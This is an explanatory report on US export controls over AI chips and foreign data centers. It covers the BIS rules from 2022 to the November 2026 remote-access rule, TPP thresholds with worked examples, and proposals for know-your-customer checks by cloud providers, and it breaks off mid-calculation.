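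Hyperscalers can offer some services that a young company would struggle to match. For example, Anthropic runs government versions of Claude in Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret work, where every user needs a security clearance. Neoclouds are investing in security too, and the security chief of one, Fluidstack, contributed to the SL5 draft. A customer that rents a neocloud's whole cluster also doesn't share its machines with other customers, and may depend on fewer shared services, such as the database whose failure brought down many of Amazon's customers.

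Reliability is hard to compare because Control Plane's count doesn't cover neoclouds. A lack of recorded outages may only mean that fewer people noticed them. A small provider with one site also can't move a customer to another site when the cooling fails.

Insolvency is the clearest difference. In November 2026, insuring CoreWeave's debt cost 11% of the amount insured per year. Under the common assumption that creditors would recover 40% of their money, that implies roughly a one-in-six chance of default within a year. The true chance is probably lower, because nervous investors pay extra for protection. A default might not shut down the machines, since lenders would want tenants to keep paying rent. But a tenant might have to move terabytes of data and find thousands of scarce chips at short notice, so it needs a current copy of its weights and data somewhere the provider doesn't control.

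## How did US export controls come to cover data centers?

US controls on AI chips began in October 2022 as limits on shipments to China. Chinese companies could still get computing power through data centers in other countries, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to look at who owned the buyer and then at how the data center was run. Up to October 2026, BIS regulated the sale of chips much more closely than their rental.

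### Why renting did not count as exporting

In the early years of cloud computing, a company's question led BIS to advise that renting out computing capacity is not an export. BIS (2009) also said that a provider had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality and did not become an exporter when a customer sent results abroad. BIS (2014) revisited the opinion for online stores whose customers use software in the cloud without downloading it.

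There were exceptions. A provider that sent controlled software to a customer was exporting that software. Americans also needed a license to provide any service they knew would directly assist missile projects in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. Training an AI model did not by itself fall under either restriction.

Part of the 2009 reasoning no longer fits how some companies rent computing power. BIS already had a rule that barred nationals of five countries from using certain exported computers remotely, but it accepted that the rule couldn't work in a cloud, where a job may move among many machines and nobody can tell which of them a customer is using. A company that rents a whole GPU cluster for five years, however, is using particular machines, and its provider knows which ones.

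### From shipments to owners

The October 2022 rule required a license to send advanced chips to China or to certain organizations on the Entity List. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) recounts the reasoning that Chinese military and intelligence services could use even small numbers of these chips to design weapons, plan operations and monitor citizens.

A Chinese company could still buy through a subsidiary in a country that the rule didn't cover. In October 2023, BIS extended the license requirement to many more destinations, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. From November 17, it also required licenses based on where a buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, which covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries everywhere.

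BIS revised the technical limits at the same time. A chip now falls into the upper tier of control, called 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800. It also falls into that tier if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Density is roughly:

performance density = TPP / area of the chip in square millimeters

A chip with a TPP of 2,400 and an area of 300 square millimeters has a density of 8, so it needs a license even though its TPP is half of 4,800. Without the density test, a buyer could build a powerful cluster from many small, efficient chips. A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers some chips that are weaker or less dense.

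### Government approval for data centers

The wider rules also covered data centers that the US government did not want to block. A cloud company in the Gulf might need a license for every large purchase. In October 2024, BIS therefore opened its Validated End User (VEU) program, which had previously served companies in China and India, to data centers outside the D:5 countries. BIS vets a validated end user in advance, and suppliers can then ship to it without a license for each shipment.

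The rule in the Federal Register (2024) set out a government counterpart to a chip maker's certification, covering customers and security rather than speed. Applicants had to list their current and potential customers, submit a plan showing how much computing power each kind of use would need, describe their security, and disclose any dealings with organizations on the Entity List. Operators had to report twice a year, and US officials could inspect the site. The host country's government also had to give assurances.

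BIS could attach conditions to an approval, such as a ban on providing computing power above a certain level to countries or organizations of concern. This let it restrict rentals without deciding that a rental was an export, but only for data center operators that applied for approval.

### The Diffusion Rule

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued a much broader rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license for upper-tier chips everywhere in the world but exempted most ordinary orders. Training the largest models takes very large clusters, so BIS reasoned that it could allow small purchases and still influence where the largest clusters were built. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it didn't cover open models or the use of any model over the internet.

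Eighteen close partners, among them Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could keep buying without a license if the chips' owners certified that they would follow certain rules. One rule barred the owners from renting out enough computing power for a company from outside the partner countries to train a controlled model. The D:5 countries stayed under the existing restrictions. All other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, faced limits on quantity.

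The rule set those limits in total processing performance (TPP). Dividing them by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives chip counts close to those in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| What the limit covered | TPP | About how many H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One owner's purchases in a year without a license | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
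| Licensed chips in one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One national VEU in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One national VEU in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

A country could double its chip allocation by signing a security agreement with the United States. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips belonging to validated companies didn't count toward the allocation. Validation was therefore the obvious way to get chips for a large data center in a country such as India.

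The rule split the data center program into national and universal VEUs. A national VEU could be a company from anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 group, but it needed approval for each country. BIS set the national VEU's allowance so that its clusters would stay about 12 months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. A universal VEU had to come from the United States or one of the 18 partners, and a single approval covered its data centers around the world.

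A company with universal status had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and the partner countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. With a million H100s, it could therefore place up to 250,000 outside the United States and the partner countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it would need at least four countries to use the full allowance. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

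These percentages suited hyperscalers. The 70,000 chips in the example are more than a whole country's basic allocation. A neocloud with 20,000 chips could put only 1,400 of them in one such country under universal status, fewer than the roughly 1,700 that any eligible buyer could get in a year without a license.

### What a validated company had to protect

For both kinds of status, BIS set security conditions much stricter than anything in Nvidia's partner program. Data centers had to meet standards in line with FedRAMP High, the US government's demanding security level for cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server area could have no windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time.

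Anyone who could enter unescorted had to pass vetting, and the company was supposed to exclude people who had worked for the Chinese government or military. It also had to stop depending on advanced chips from Chinese companies and account for its own controlled chips twice a year, including any that were lost or broken.

The company had to store model weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through every connection to those devices. Any connection fast enough for someone to extract the weights in six months or less had to be a narrow interface built for a purpose such as answering prompts. For a model with two terabytes of weights, that threshold is about one megabit per second, slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

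Validated companies also could not train the most advanced models for customers from outside the partner countries without permission. Renting out chips to run finished models, known as inference, remained legal. This was an early attempt to regulate how tenants used a data center, but a provider might struggle to tell training from inference if the tenant controlled the software.

### Dropped before most duties began

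Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. That month BIS announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and told its enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The strictest security requirements were not due until January 2026, so BIS never enforced them.

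The validation programs probably saw little use. The 2024 version lasted just over three months before BIS rewrote it in the Diffusion Rule, and applicants needed assurances from their governments and approval from several US agencies. Companies could apply for universal or national status from January 2025, but after May the limits that made it valuable no longer applied in practice. BIS lists approved companies in its regulations, but there seems to be no published count of data centers among them. The programs therefore show more about what the government wanted from a trusted data center than about whether such approval works.

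The text stayed in the regulations long after the policy ended. In late August 2026, CustomsMobile still showed the conditions for validated companies, which were awaiting formal repeal. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had found by the end of May that BIS hadn't completed the notifications to Congress that its non-enforcement policy required.

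BIS tried to close part of the gap with warnings. In May 2025 it said it might put a foreign company on the Entity List for training certain AI models on behalf of Chinese parties, even if the company had violated no export rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* gives models that could support weapons of mass destruction as an example. A cloud provider that depends on American chips would take that threat seriously, but the warning set no computing power threshold above which the provider had to refuse a customer.

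### Selling to China, with conditions

In January 2026, the Trump administration loosened the controls on China itself. Until then, BIS's default had been to deny applications to send upper-tier chips there. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) changed this to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 and faster memory, qualifies for this review.

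The seller must show that its exports to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The limit applies to each product separately and counts shipments since its launch. If Nvidia had sold 400,000 H200s in the United States, it could seek licenses to export up to 200,000 to China and Macau. A chip designed only for the Chinese market would have no American sales and therefore no allowance under this policy.

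An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment before it leaves the United States. The seller must also certify that the exports won't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports that President Trump also tied approval of H200 sales to a 25% fee.

The rule also covers people who use the chips remotely. The seller must describe the Chinese recipient's know-your-customer checks and list any intended cloud customers that are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or that belong to companies from those places. Military users may not have remote access. If the recipient rents out the chips, it may not give models trained on them to anyone not named in the application unless BIS agrees.

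But most of this information comes from the recipient. BIS reserves the right to check the seller's statements by any method it considers appropriate, but it doesn't explain in the rule how it would inspect a Chinese data center's customer records.

Oddly, BIS could consider a Shenzhen company's application for H200s on its merits but would still presume a denial for the same company's subsidiary in Singapore. The new policy has produced little lasting trade. Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China by its November 2026 earnings call, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*.

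### The guidance of May 2026

After BIS retreated from the Diffusion Rule, exporters began to ask whether they could sell upper-tier chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country like Singapore. The 2023 requirement for companies with Chinese parents originally had its own section of the regulations, but the Diffusion Rule moved the part about upper-tier chips into its new worldwide license requirement, which BIS then stopped enforcing. The part about weaker, lower-tier chips stayed where it was, so only the more powerful chips were in doubt.

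BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, stated that these sales still needed a license. More than two weeks later, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the requirement also covered products containing the chips, which would include a server full of H100s.

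The move between sections also removed a condition. Under the 2023 version, a seller broke the rule only if it had "knowledge" that the chips were going to such a company. The current section has no such requirement (Hogan Lovells, *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, 2026). A distributor that sells to a Malaysian company with a hidden parent in Shenzhen can now be liable even if it had no reason to suspect the connection. Sellers therefore have a stronger reason to investigate ownership, but honest ones can still be liable if a shell company hides its owner well.

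BIS let "bona fide" data center operators that already had the chips go on using and servicing them until further notice. It didn't define "bona fide", and Baker McKenzie advises operators to review their obligations whenever they take on customers, add capacity or change their services.

The guidance concerned sales and transfers of hardware, so it didn't affect chip rentals to Chinese tenants abroad. BIS addressed those rentals in November 2026.

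### Congress wants a say

BIS made all these changes by regulation or guidance, and a later administration could reverse them the same way. Several members of Congress want to write firmer limits into law and have tried to attach them to the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for decades.

The GAIN AI Act would have made American chip makers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The Senate passed it in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final defense bill that December, according to Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025). Nvidia had lobbied against the act with White House support. Even so, BIS borrowed the idea in a rule it issued a few weeks later, which required sellers to certify that exports to China wouldn't delay American orders.

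The AI Overwatch Act originally gave Congress a role in individual licenses, modeled on its review of major arms sales. The Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain exports, and Congress could block them with a joint resolution. A House committee approved the bill 42–2 in January 2026 (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Congress's power to block exports would be limited because the president could veto the resolution, and probably would if the administration wanted to grant the license.

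Opponents said the bill took control of chip exports away from President Trump. The activist Laura Loomer added that a Democratic House could use it to approve sales to China. Loomer's claim doesn't match the bill as introduced, which let Congress block licenses but not grant them. Brian Mast, the Republican who proposed the bill, dismissed the criticism as Nvidia's lobbying points.

The bill has since become stricter. The version now heading for the defense bill would stop sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centers. The White House added provisions on overseas data centers, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), although as of November it had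 not endorsed the whole bill.

On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that negotiators needed to include the AI Overwatch Act in the final defense bill, The Business Times reports. The bill is also due to include the Chip Security Act, on tracking exported chips, and the Match Act, on chipmaking equipment. As of early December, none of the three is law, because Congress has yet to pass the bill and send it to the president.

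## What does the November 2026 rule on remote access require?

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) while Congress was still debating remote access. Since November 19, 2026, a supplier has needed a US license to send controlled AI chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the site provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or another embargoed country. Data center operators may also need a license for chips they already have. This is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately but can change after the public comment period, which ends on January 19, 2027.

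The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants to keep these companies from training advanced models on American chips they aren't allowed to buy. BIS said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. WilmerHale takes this unusual credit as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

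### Covered chips and the meaning of knowledge

The main provision is section 744.24, a new part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It applies to both tiers of controlled AI chips, 3A090.a and 3A090.b, to servers containing them, and to related software and technology. High-bandwidth memory, which has its own category, is exempt. A supplier that knows of the prohibited use can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server. US rules often disregard a small share of American parts in foreign goods, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that this allowance doesn't apply here.

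Under the rule, a restricted company is one that has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent does. The rule applies to data centers in any foreign country, including friendly ones, but not to those in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. As National Law Review points out, the rule's text therefore doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas.

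"Knowledge" has its usual broad meaning in export law, but section 744.24 adds a duty to collect evidence. A supplier must obtain information about the data center's own customer checks, including whether restricted companies or persons directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data center will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The presumption would apply even if the data center could not answer because it had promised its customers confidentiality.

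Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets the words "or control" as broadening the meaning of "ultimate parent" beyond ownership. A Tokyo startup might then be restricted if a Beijing fund holds only a minority stake but appoints most of the board. BIS says it wants to prevent companies from escaping the rule through restructurings or spinoffs.

### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

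The rule requires a license once restricted companies have access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of TPP over the relevant chips. BIS doesn't give this threshold as a number of chips. The conversions below are National Law Review's estimates, based on the manufacturers' performance claims.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
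| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack, with 72 GPUs | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack, with 72 GPUs | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The 512-GPU cluster used in earlier examples would be under the threshold with H100s, at 8.1 million TPP, but well over it with B200s, at 18.4 million. Small differences in a chip's rated speed can also determine whether a cluster exceeds the threshold. Three GB300 racks come to about 11.7 million TPP by this estimate, which assumes 54,000 per GPU, but they would exceed 12 million if each GPU were rated above 55,556. A provider near the threshold needs the manufacturer's figures for the exact version of the chip it owns.

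The threshold is low by the industry's standards. At $3 per GPU-hour, 758 H100s rent for about $20 million a year, and with cooling they draw a little over one megawatt. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. OpenAI was using more than 2,000 times as many chips at the end of 2025. The Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary buyer receive more than twice as much computing power each year without a license, though that limit applied to purchases rather than access.

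TPP measures speed rather than the amount of work done. The threshold therefore seems to cover a restricted company that rents 1,000 H100s for a day, but not one that rents 700 for five years, even though the second company gets far more computing.

### Several sites, several customers

The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which have physical or digital connections that let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't stay under it by dividing a customer's chips between two linked buildings. A hyperscaler that lets customers move work freely between regions might have to count many sites together. Two unconnected sites with the same owner do not seem to meet the definition. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing capacity that serves restricted companies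 from the rest.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds the rule unclear on whether an operator must add up the computing power it rents to different restricted companies. Suppose 100 unrelated Chinese companies each rent 10 H100s from the same operator. No customer comes close to the threshold, but together they use 15.8 million TPP. A cautious operator would add up their use, at least until BIS clarifies the point.

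### Customers in the middle

Section 744.24 covers computing power provided "to or for" restricted companies, so providing it through an intermediary still requires a license. BIS explains in the preamble that this includes renting to an unrestricted customer that trains or helps train a model for a restricted company, or provides models to one.

The computing used in training for hire is fairly easy to measure. If a German laboratory rents 1,000 H100s to build a model for a bank in Shanghai, the whole cluster is used for the bank. Measurement is harder for companies that provide models. An inference company might rent 5,000 H100s and have thousands of customers, a dozen of them Chinese. Counting only the computing those dozen use could be reasonable, but the preamble's description would also fit counting everything the company rents. The difference could decide whether the cloud provider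 it rents from needs a license.

### The exception for recommendation systems

A data center doesn't need a license for computing power that restricted companies use only for a "commercial recommender system". This is software that ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content, as when a shopping site lists things a customer might like. BIS considers such software a smaller national security threat. The exception would presumably help Chinese-owned retailers and social media companies that serve customers abroad.

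The system must be designed and used only for recommendations. The exception does not cover anything that generates new text, images, video or software. The supplier must also tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power is involved and what checks it carried out, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A GPU used to rank videos can later be used to train a language model, and a provider that rents out whole machines may not be able to detect the change.

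Katten also found an apparent contradiction between the text of the rule, which exempts recommendation systems, and part of the preamble, which says operators may keep serving them for 90 days and then need a license. An operator should get an answer from BIS before relying on the exemption.

### Three invented data centers

The first is in Norway and has 2,000 H100s. A Chinese carmaker's European subsidiary rents 600 of them, or 9.5 million TPP, and Norwegian companies rent the rest. The site has 31.7 million TPP, but only the restricted company's share counts, so section 744.24 doesn't require a license. The carmaker could rent another 157 chips before the section required one. If the site had only 1,000 chips, however, the carmaker would use 60% of them and a separate test would apply. BIS now reads its October 2023 rule as covering exports to a data center where a restricted company is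 the main remote user, using more than half of the total computing power. As BIS describes it, this test has no minimum size.

The second data center operates from two linked sites in Japan. Since 2025, each has supplied 200 B200s to the Tokyo subsidiary of a Shanghai games company. Each site is under the threshold at 7.2 million TPP, but together they exceed it at 14.4 million, so the operator must get a license or reduce the customer's access to 333 chips. The rule could affect the operator's other business even more. The license requirement applies to controlled chips going to a data center that provides the restricted access, and its wording doesn't limit it to chips the restricted company will use. A supplier would therefore need a license to deliver new GPUs to the operator even if they were all for a hospital in Osaka. The exception might apply if the games company used its chips only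 to recommend games to players, but it would stop applying once the company used them to generate artwork.

A Polish neocloud opens the third data center in 2027 with 3,000 H100s. All its customers are European, and the supplier ships without a license. A year later, one customer, a German company that rents 1,000 of the chips, agrees to train a model for a client in Beijing. The restricted use is now 15.8 million TPP. No chip has moved and the neocloud has the same customers, but BIS would treat the change as a new transfer that needs its approval. The neocloud is responsible for obtaining that approval, even though it may know nothing about the German company's client. It might lack the "knowledge" that the section requires if it had no reason to suspect anything, but that would be hard to argue if newspapers had reported the contract.

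### Duties and deadlines

| Who | What they must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Obtain and keep information about the data center's customer checks | Before shipping |
| Supplier | Notify the recipient that a later restricted use needs BIS approval, and that it must follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance | With shipments made without a license |
| Operator | Get a license before starting to provide restricted access above the threshold | Before the change |
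| Operator already providing such access | Get a license to continue | By February 17, 2027 |

Once the Polish neocloud has received the written notice in the second row, it can't easily argue that it thought the rules stopped applying when the chips were delivered. In its general guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security lets a company rely on what a customer tells it unless there are warning signs, but warns companies not to "self-blind". A policy of avoiding bad news can make the penalty worse.

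The rule doesn't permanently exempt restricted customers that signed up before it. Data centers that were already providing them with a "significant" volume of computing got 90 days, until February 17, to obtain a license. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that applying by then isn't enough. The provision on existing arrangements doesn't define "significant". The obvious reading is 12 million TPP, which WilmerHale thinks BIS probably meant.

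An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions", which seems to mean trouble getting more chips. This could be a severe penalty for a growing neocloud but a mild one for a company that already has all the hardware it needs.

BIS will review applications case by case. Direct sales of the most powerful chips to restricted companies still usually face a presumption of denial, so a Chinese company may have a better chance of renting 1,000 advanced chips in Japan than of buying them. BIS can also notify an individual company that it needs a license for a particular customer or destination.

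BIS claims that its reading of the 2023 rule, including the 50% test, isn't new. In its view, selling chips "for an entity" in China always included selling them to a foreign data center used mainly by that entity. It urges companies that violated the requirement to report themselves, though Katten advises talking to a lawyer first. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements contestable. They are also hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier behavior, because Chinese companies rented chips in Southeast Asia for years and BIS apparently published nothing in that time to suggest that its 2023 rule forbade this.

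### Licenses for five countries

The rule also requires suppliers to get a license to send controlled AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever the recipient plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. In reviewing an application, it will weigh national security, the strength of the country's export controls and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

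Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States can receive the chips without this license. CoreWeave, for example, could equip a data center in Malaysia under the exemption, but its British competitor Nscale could not. The supplier must report each exempt transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report includes the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product and its classification, its TPP, the quantity and the date (National Law Review, 2026). These reports should give BIS a fairly good record of how many chips American companies have received in the five countries, but they won't show who rents them.

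The exemption applies only to the license requirement based on location. If CoreWeave rented 800 H100s in Malaysia to a Shenzhen company, section 744.24 would still apply.

Shipments on their way on November 19 could continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days. Holland & Knight also describes a license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies. BIS's summary, however, lists only the five countries.

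BIS wants their governments to help and warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further license requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. Individual companies could be added to the Entity List.

### What happened to the Diffusion Rule

The new rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. It removes the country tiers, the worldwide license requirement, the controls on model weights and the special status for approved data centers. In many cases, a Polish or Indian company can now buy American AI chips without a license if it has no restricted parent and doesn't provide restricted access above the threshold.

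BIS kept the worldwide rule that extends its authority to chips made abroad with US technology. Without it, section 744.24 might not have covered a chip shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Japan.

BIS also made it harder for Chinese designers to get advanced chips made abroad. Foundries and packaging companies now have fewer ways to show that a designer's chip falls outside the controls. Holland & Knight expects this to immediately disrupt some designers in other countries, notably Israel, unless BIS has already approved them.

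### Can BIS regulate a service?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology. A company that rents out computing power sends its customer none of these, as BIS advised in 2009 and 2014, so Congress may not have given BIS the power to require licenses for rentals.

BIS answers that it is regulating the chip. An exported H100 remains subject to the EAR for as long as it is abroad, and a change in an item's end use counts as an in-country transfer. BIS therefore reasons that if a data center switches its chips from a permitted use to a prohibited one, in this case a rental, a transfer has taken place and the chips may need a license.

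This argument has some merit. Export rules have long restricted what buyers may do with goods after delivery, for example by forbidding their use in missile projects. BIS has also not restricted data centers in the United States, as one would expect if it were regulating exported goods rather than cloud services in general.

But in the Polish example, this theory requires a broad definition of end use. The neocloud rents out computing power both before and after the German company finds its client in Beijing. BIS can call this a change of end use only if it defines a chip's use by who the client is, even though that client may be two contracts away from the chip's owner. The Beijing client is also not an end user in the traditional sense, because it never receives the chip.

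BIS also weakened its case by supporting the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its authority to remote access through cloud services. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a change in the law. BIS's support for the bill suggests this but doesn't prove it, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have.

The theory is strongest for new shipments, where there is plainly an export. If a supplier is about to export 1,000 GPUs, BIS can attach conditions based on how the buyer will use them. The theory is weakest for the existing arrangements that got 90 days. The Japanese operator has served the games company since 2025, so its use of the chips didn't change when the rule took effect. Without a change in use, it's hard to see what would count as a transfer. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition a license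 for such an arrangement would lift.

An operator might therefore have a good legal argument but still be unwise to rely on it. Even if a court decided that BIS could not require licenses for existing rentals, the operator would need more chips at some point, and BIS has much clearer authority over shipments of those chips.

Congress could settle the question, but the Remote Access Security Act has passed only the House of Representatives. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. If the AI Overwatch Act's limits on remote access become law, BIS would probably have firmer authority over future rentals, but its claims about rentals since 2023 would still depend on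 the older rules.

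## What should a cloud provider know about its customers and their workloads?

A cloud provider should know who owns and controls each large customer, how much computing power that customer uses and whether it passes any on to others. Contracts and bills contain much of this information. The provider can also use power and network data to tell, with some errors, whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, without reading any code or prompts. In 2024 the US government proposed requiring identity checks for foreign customers, but the proposal appears to have stalled.

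### The case for checks at the cloud

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the United States require companies that supply large amounts of AI computing power to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks. At the time, US cloud providers did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips.

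The main argument for customer checks is that a government can control rentals more precisely than sales. Nobody can recall an exported chip, but a provider can limit or cut off a tenant's computing power at any time. Providers already count chip-hours for billing. Few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, so the checks would affect few customers.

The idea comes from US banking rules, which require banks to identify their customers and the people behind them, watch for changes and report suspicious activity. Under the proposal, a company that wanted a very large amount of computing power would give the provider proof of incorporation, the names of its directors, and details of anyone who owns at least 25% of it or has substantial control over it. It would also explain what it planned to do. The provider would look into anyone to whom the company sublet capacity, because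 a reseller's customers could otherwise stay unknown to the chips' owner.

Egan and Heim would start with a threshold of about the total number of operations used to train GPT-4. The provider would get warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would end the customer's access at 100% if the checks were still incomplete. They expect few borderline cases, because most customers either stay far below such a threshold or plan from the start to exceed it.

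Bank reporting rules have also had problems with enforcement, evasion and cost. US regulators didn't enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act for more than a decade, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Some customers then split their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. Fighting financial crime cost US financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. A scheme for a handful of AI developers would cost far less, but one that covered every cloud account could be expensive.

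### Four jobs for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) extended the argument from identity checks to four roles and assessed how well providers could perform each with existing technology.

| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protects buildings, hardware and networks | Good enough against opportunistic attackers, but not against well-funded experts |
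| Record keeping | Keeps identity, billing and usage records | High |
| Verifying | Checks who the customer is and whether its use matches what it declared | Likely for identity and large workloads, but not for details of code or data |
| Enforcing | Limits or ends access | High for a whole account, but not yet possible for a particular model |

Record keeping is the least intrusive of the last three, because records can sit unused until investigators need them after an incident. Verification requires the provider to examine customers who may have done nothing wrong. Heim and colleagues want to keep verification separate from enforcement. A government might order a provider to suspend a customer based on the government's own intelligence, and a provider that finds a discrepancy might only need to ask the customer about it. A customer with 29,000 H100s at $3 per GPU-hour would lose about $2.1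 million in computing time for each day it was suspended by mistake.

A provider also has a financial interest in the customers it inspects. A neocloud that gets more than half its revenue from one customer, as CoreWeave did in 2024, would risk its business by reporting that customer. Heim and colleagues are most concerned about providers that have invested in an AI developer or are part of the same company, because both sides gain from fast progress and could collude on false reports. They suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licenses for providers.

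### The US proposal for compulsory checks

In January 2021, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify and record the identity of foreign customers. The order targeted malicious cyber activity rather than AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 added a duty for providers to report foreign customers who used US clouds to train very large models. The threshold was initially 10²⁶ operations, and developers also had to report their own training runs above it.

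The Commerce Department combined the two in a proposed rule on January 29, 2024 (Crowell & Moring, 2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule would apply to US cloud infrastructure providers and their foreign resellers. Each would need a written program for identifying customers and their beneficial owners, and many would have to collect more information than they already did (Kelley Drye, *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services and AI*, 2024). Companies would have had a year to comply after a final rule (Mondaq, 2024).

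Providers would also have had to report when foreign customers trained large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes that this definition might include every sufficiently large model, and that the Commerce Secretary would set the technical details later. Providers therefore couldn't tell in advance how many reports they would have to file. The government could have ordered them to restrict access for a foreign account or a whole jurisdiction with a pattern of malicious cyber activity. It would not have gained explicit power to stop a training run on the grounds that the resulting model might be dangerous.

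The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal had no coherent logic for which services it covered. It also argued that the department hadn't explained what a "risk-based" program would require. The first complaint has some merit. The proposal covered all foreign customers, so a provider would have had to check a Canadian bakery renting a small server for its website as well as a laboratory renting 10,000 GPUs. Heim and colleagues would limit the checks to customers large enough to develop or run the most advanced models.

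AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), based on a copy from March 2025. There seems to be no public record of a final rule or a formal withdrawal since then. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and his administration's June 2026 order instead includes a voluntary framework for access to advanced models, according to Linklaters (2026). The revocation removed the main basis for the reports on training runs, but the Commerce Department could still revive the identity checks because they rest on the 2021 order.

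### How much hardware 10²⁶ operations takes

The number of chips needed for a training run depends on their speed, how much of that speed the run achieves (its utilization), and how long it lasts:

chips = total operations / (peak speed × utilization × time in seconds)

An H100 has a peak speed of 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds, and 40% is a plausible utilization. The calculation is then:

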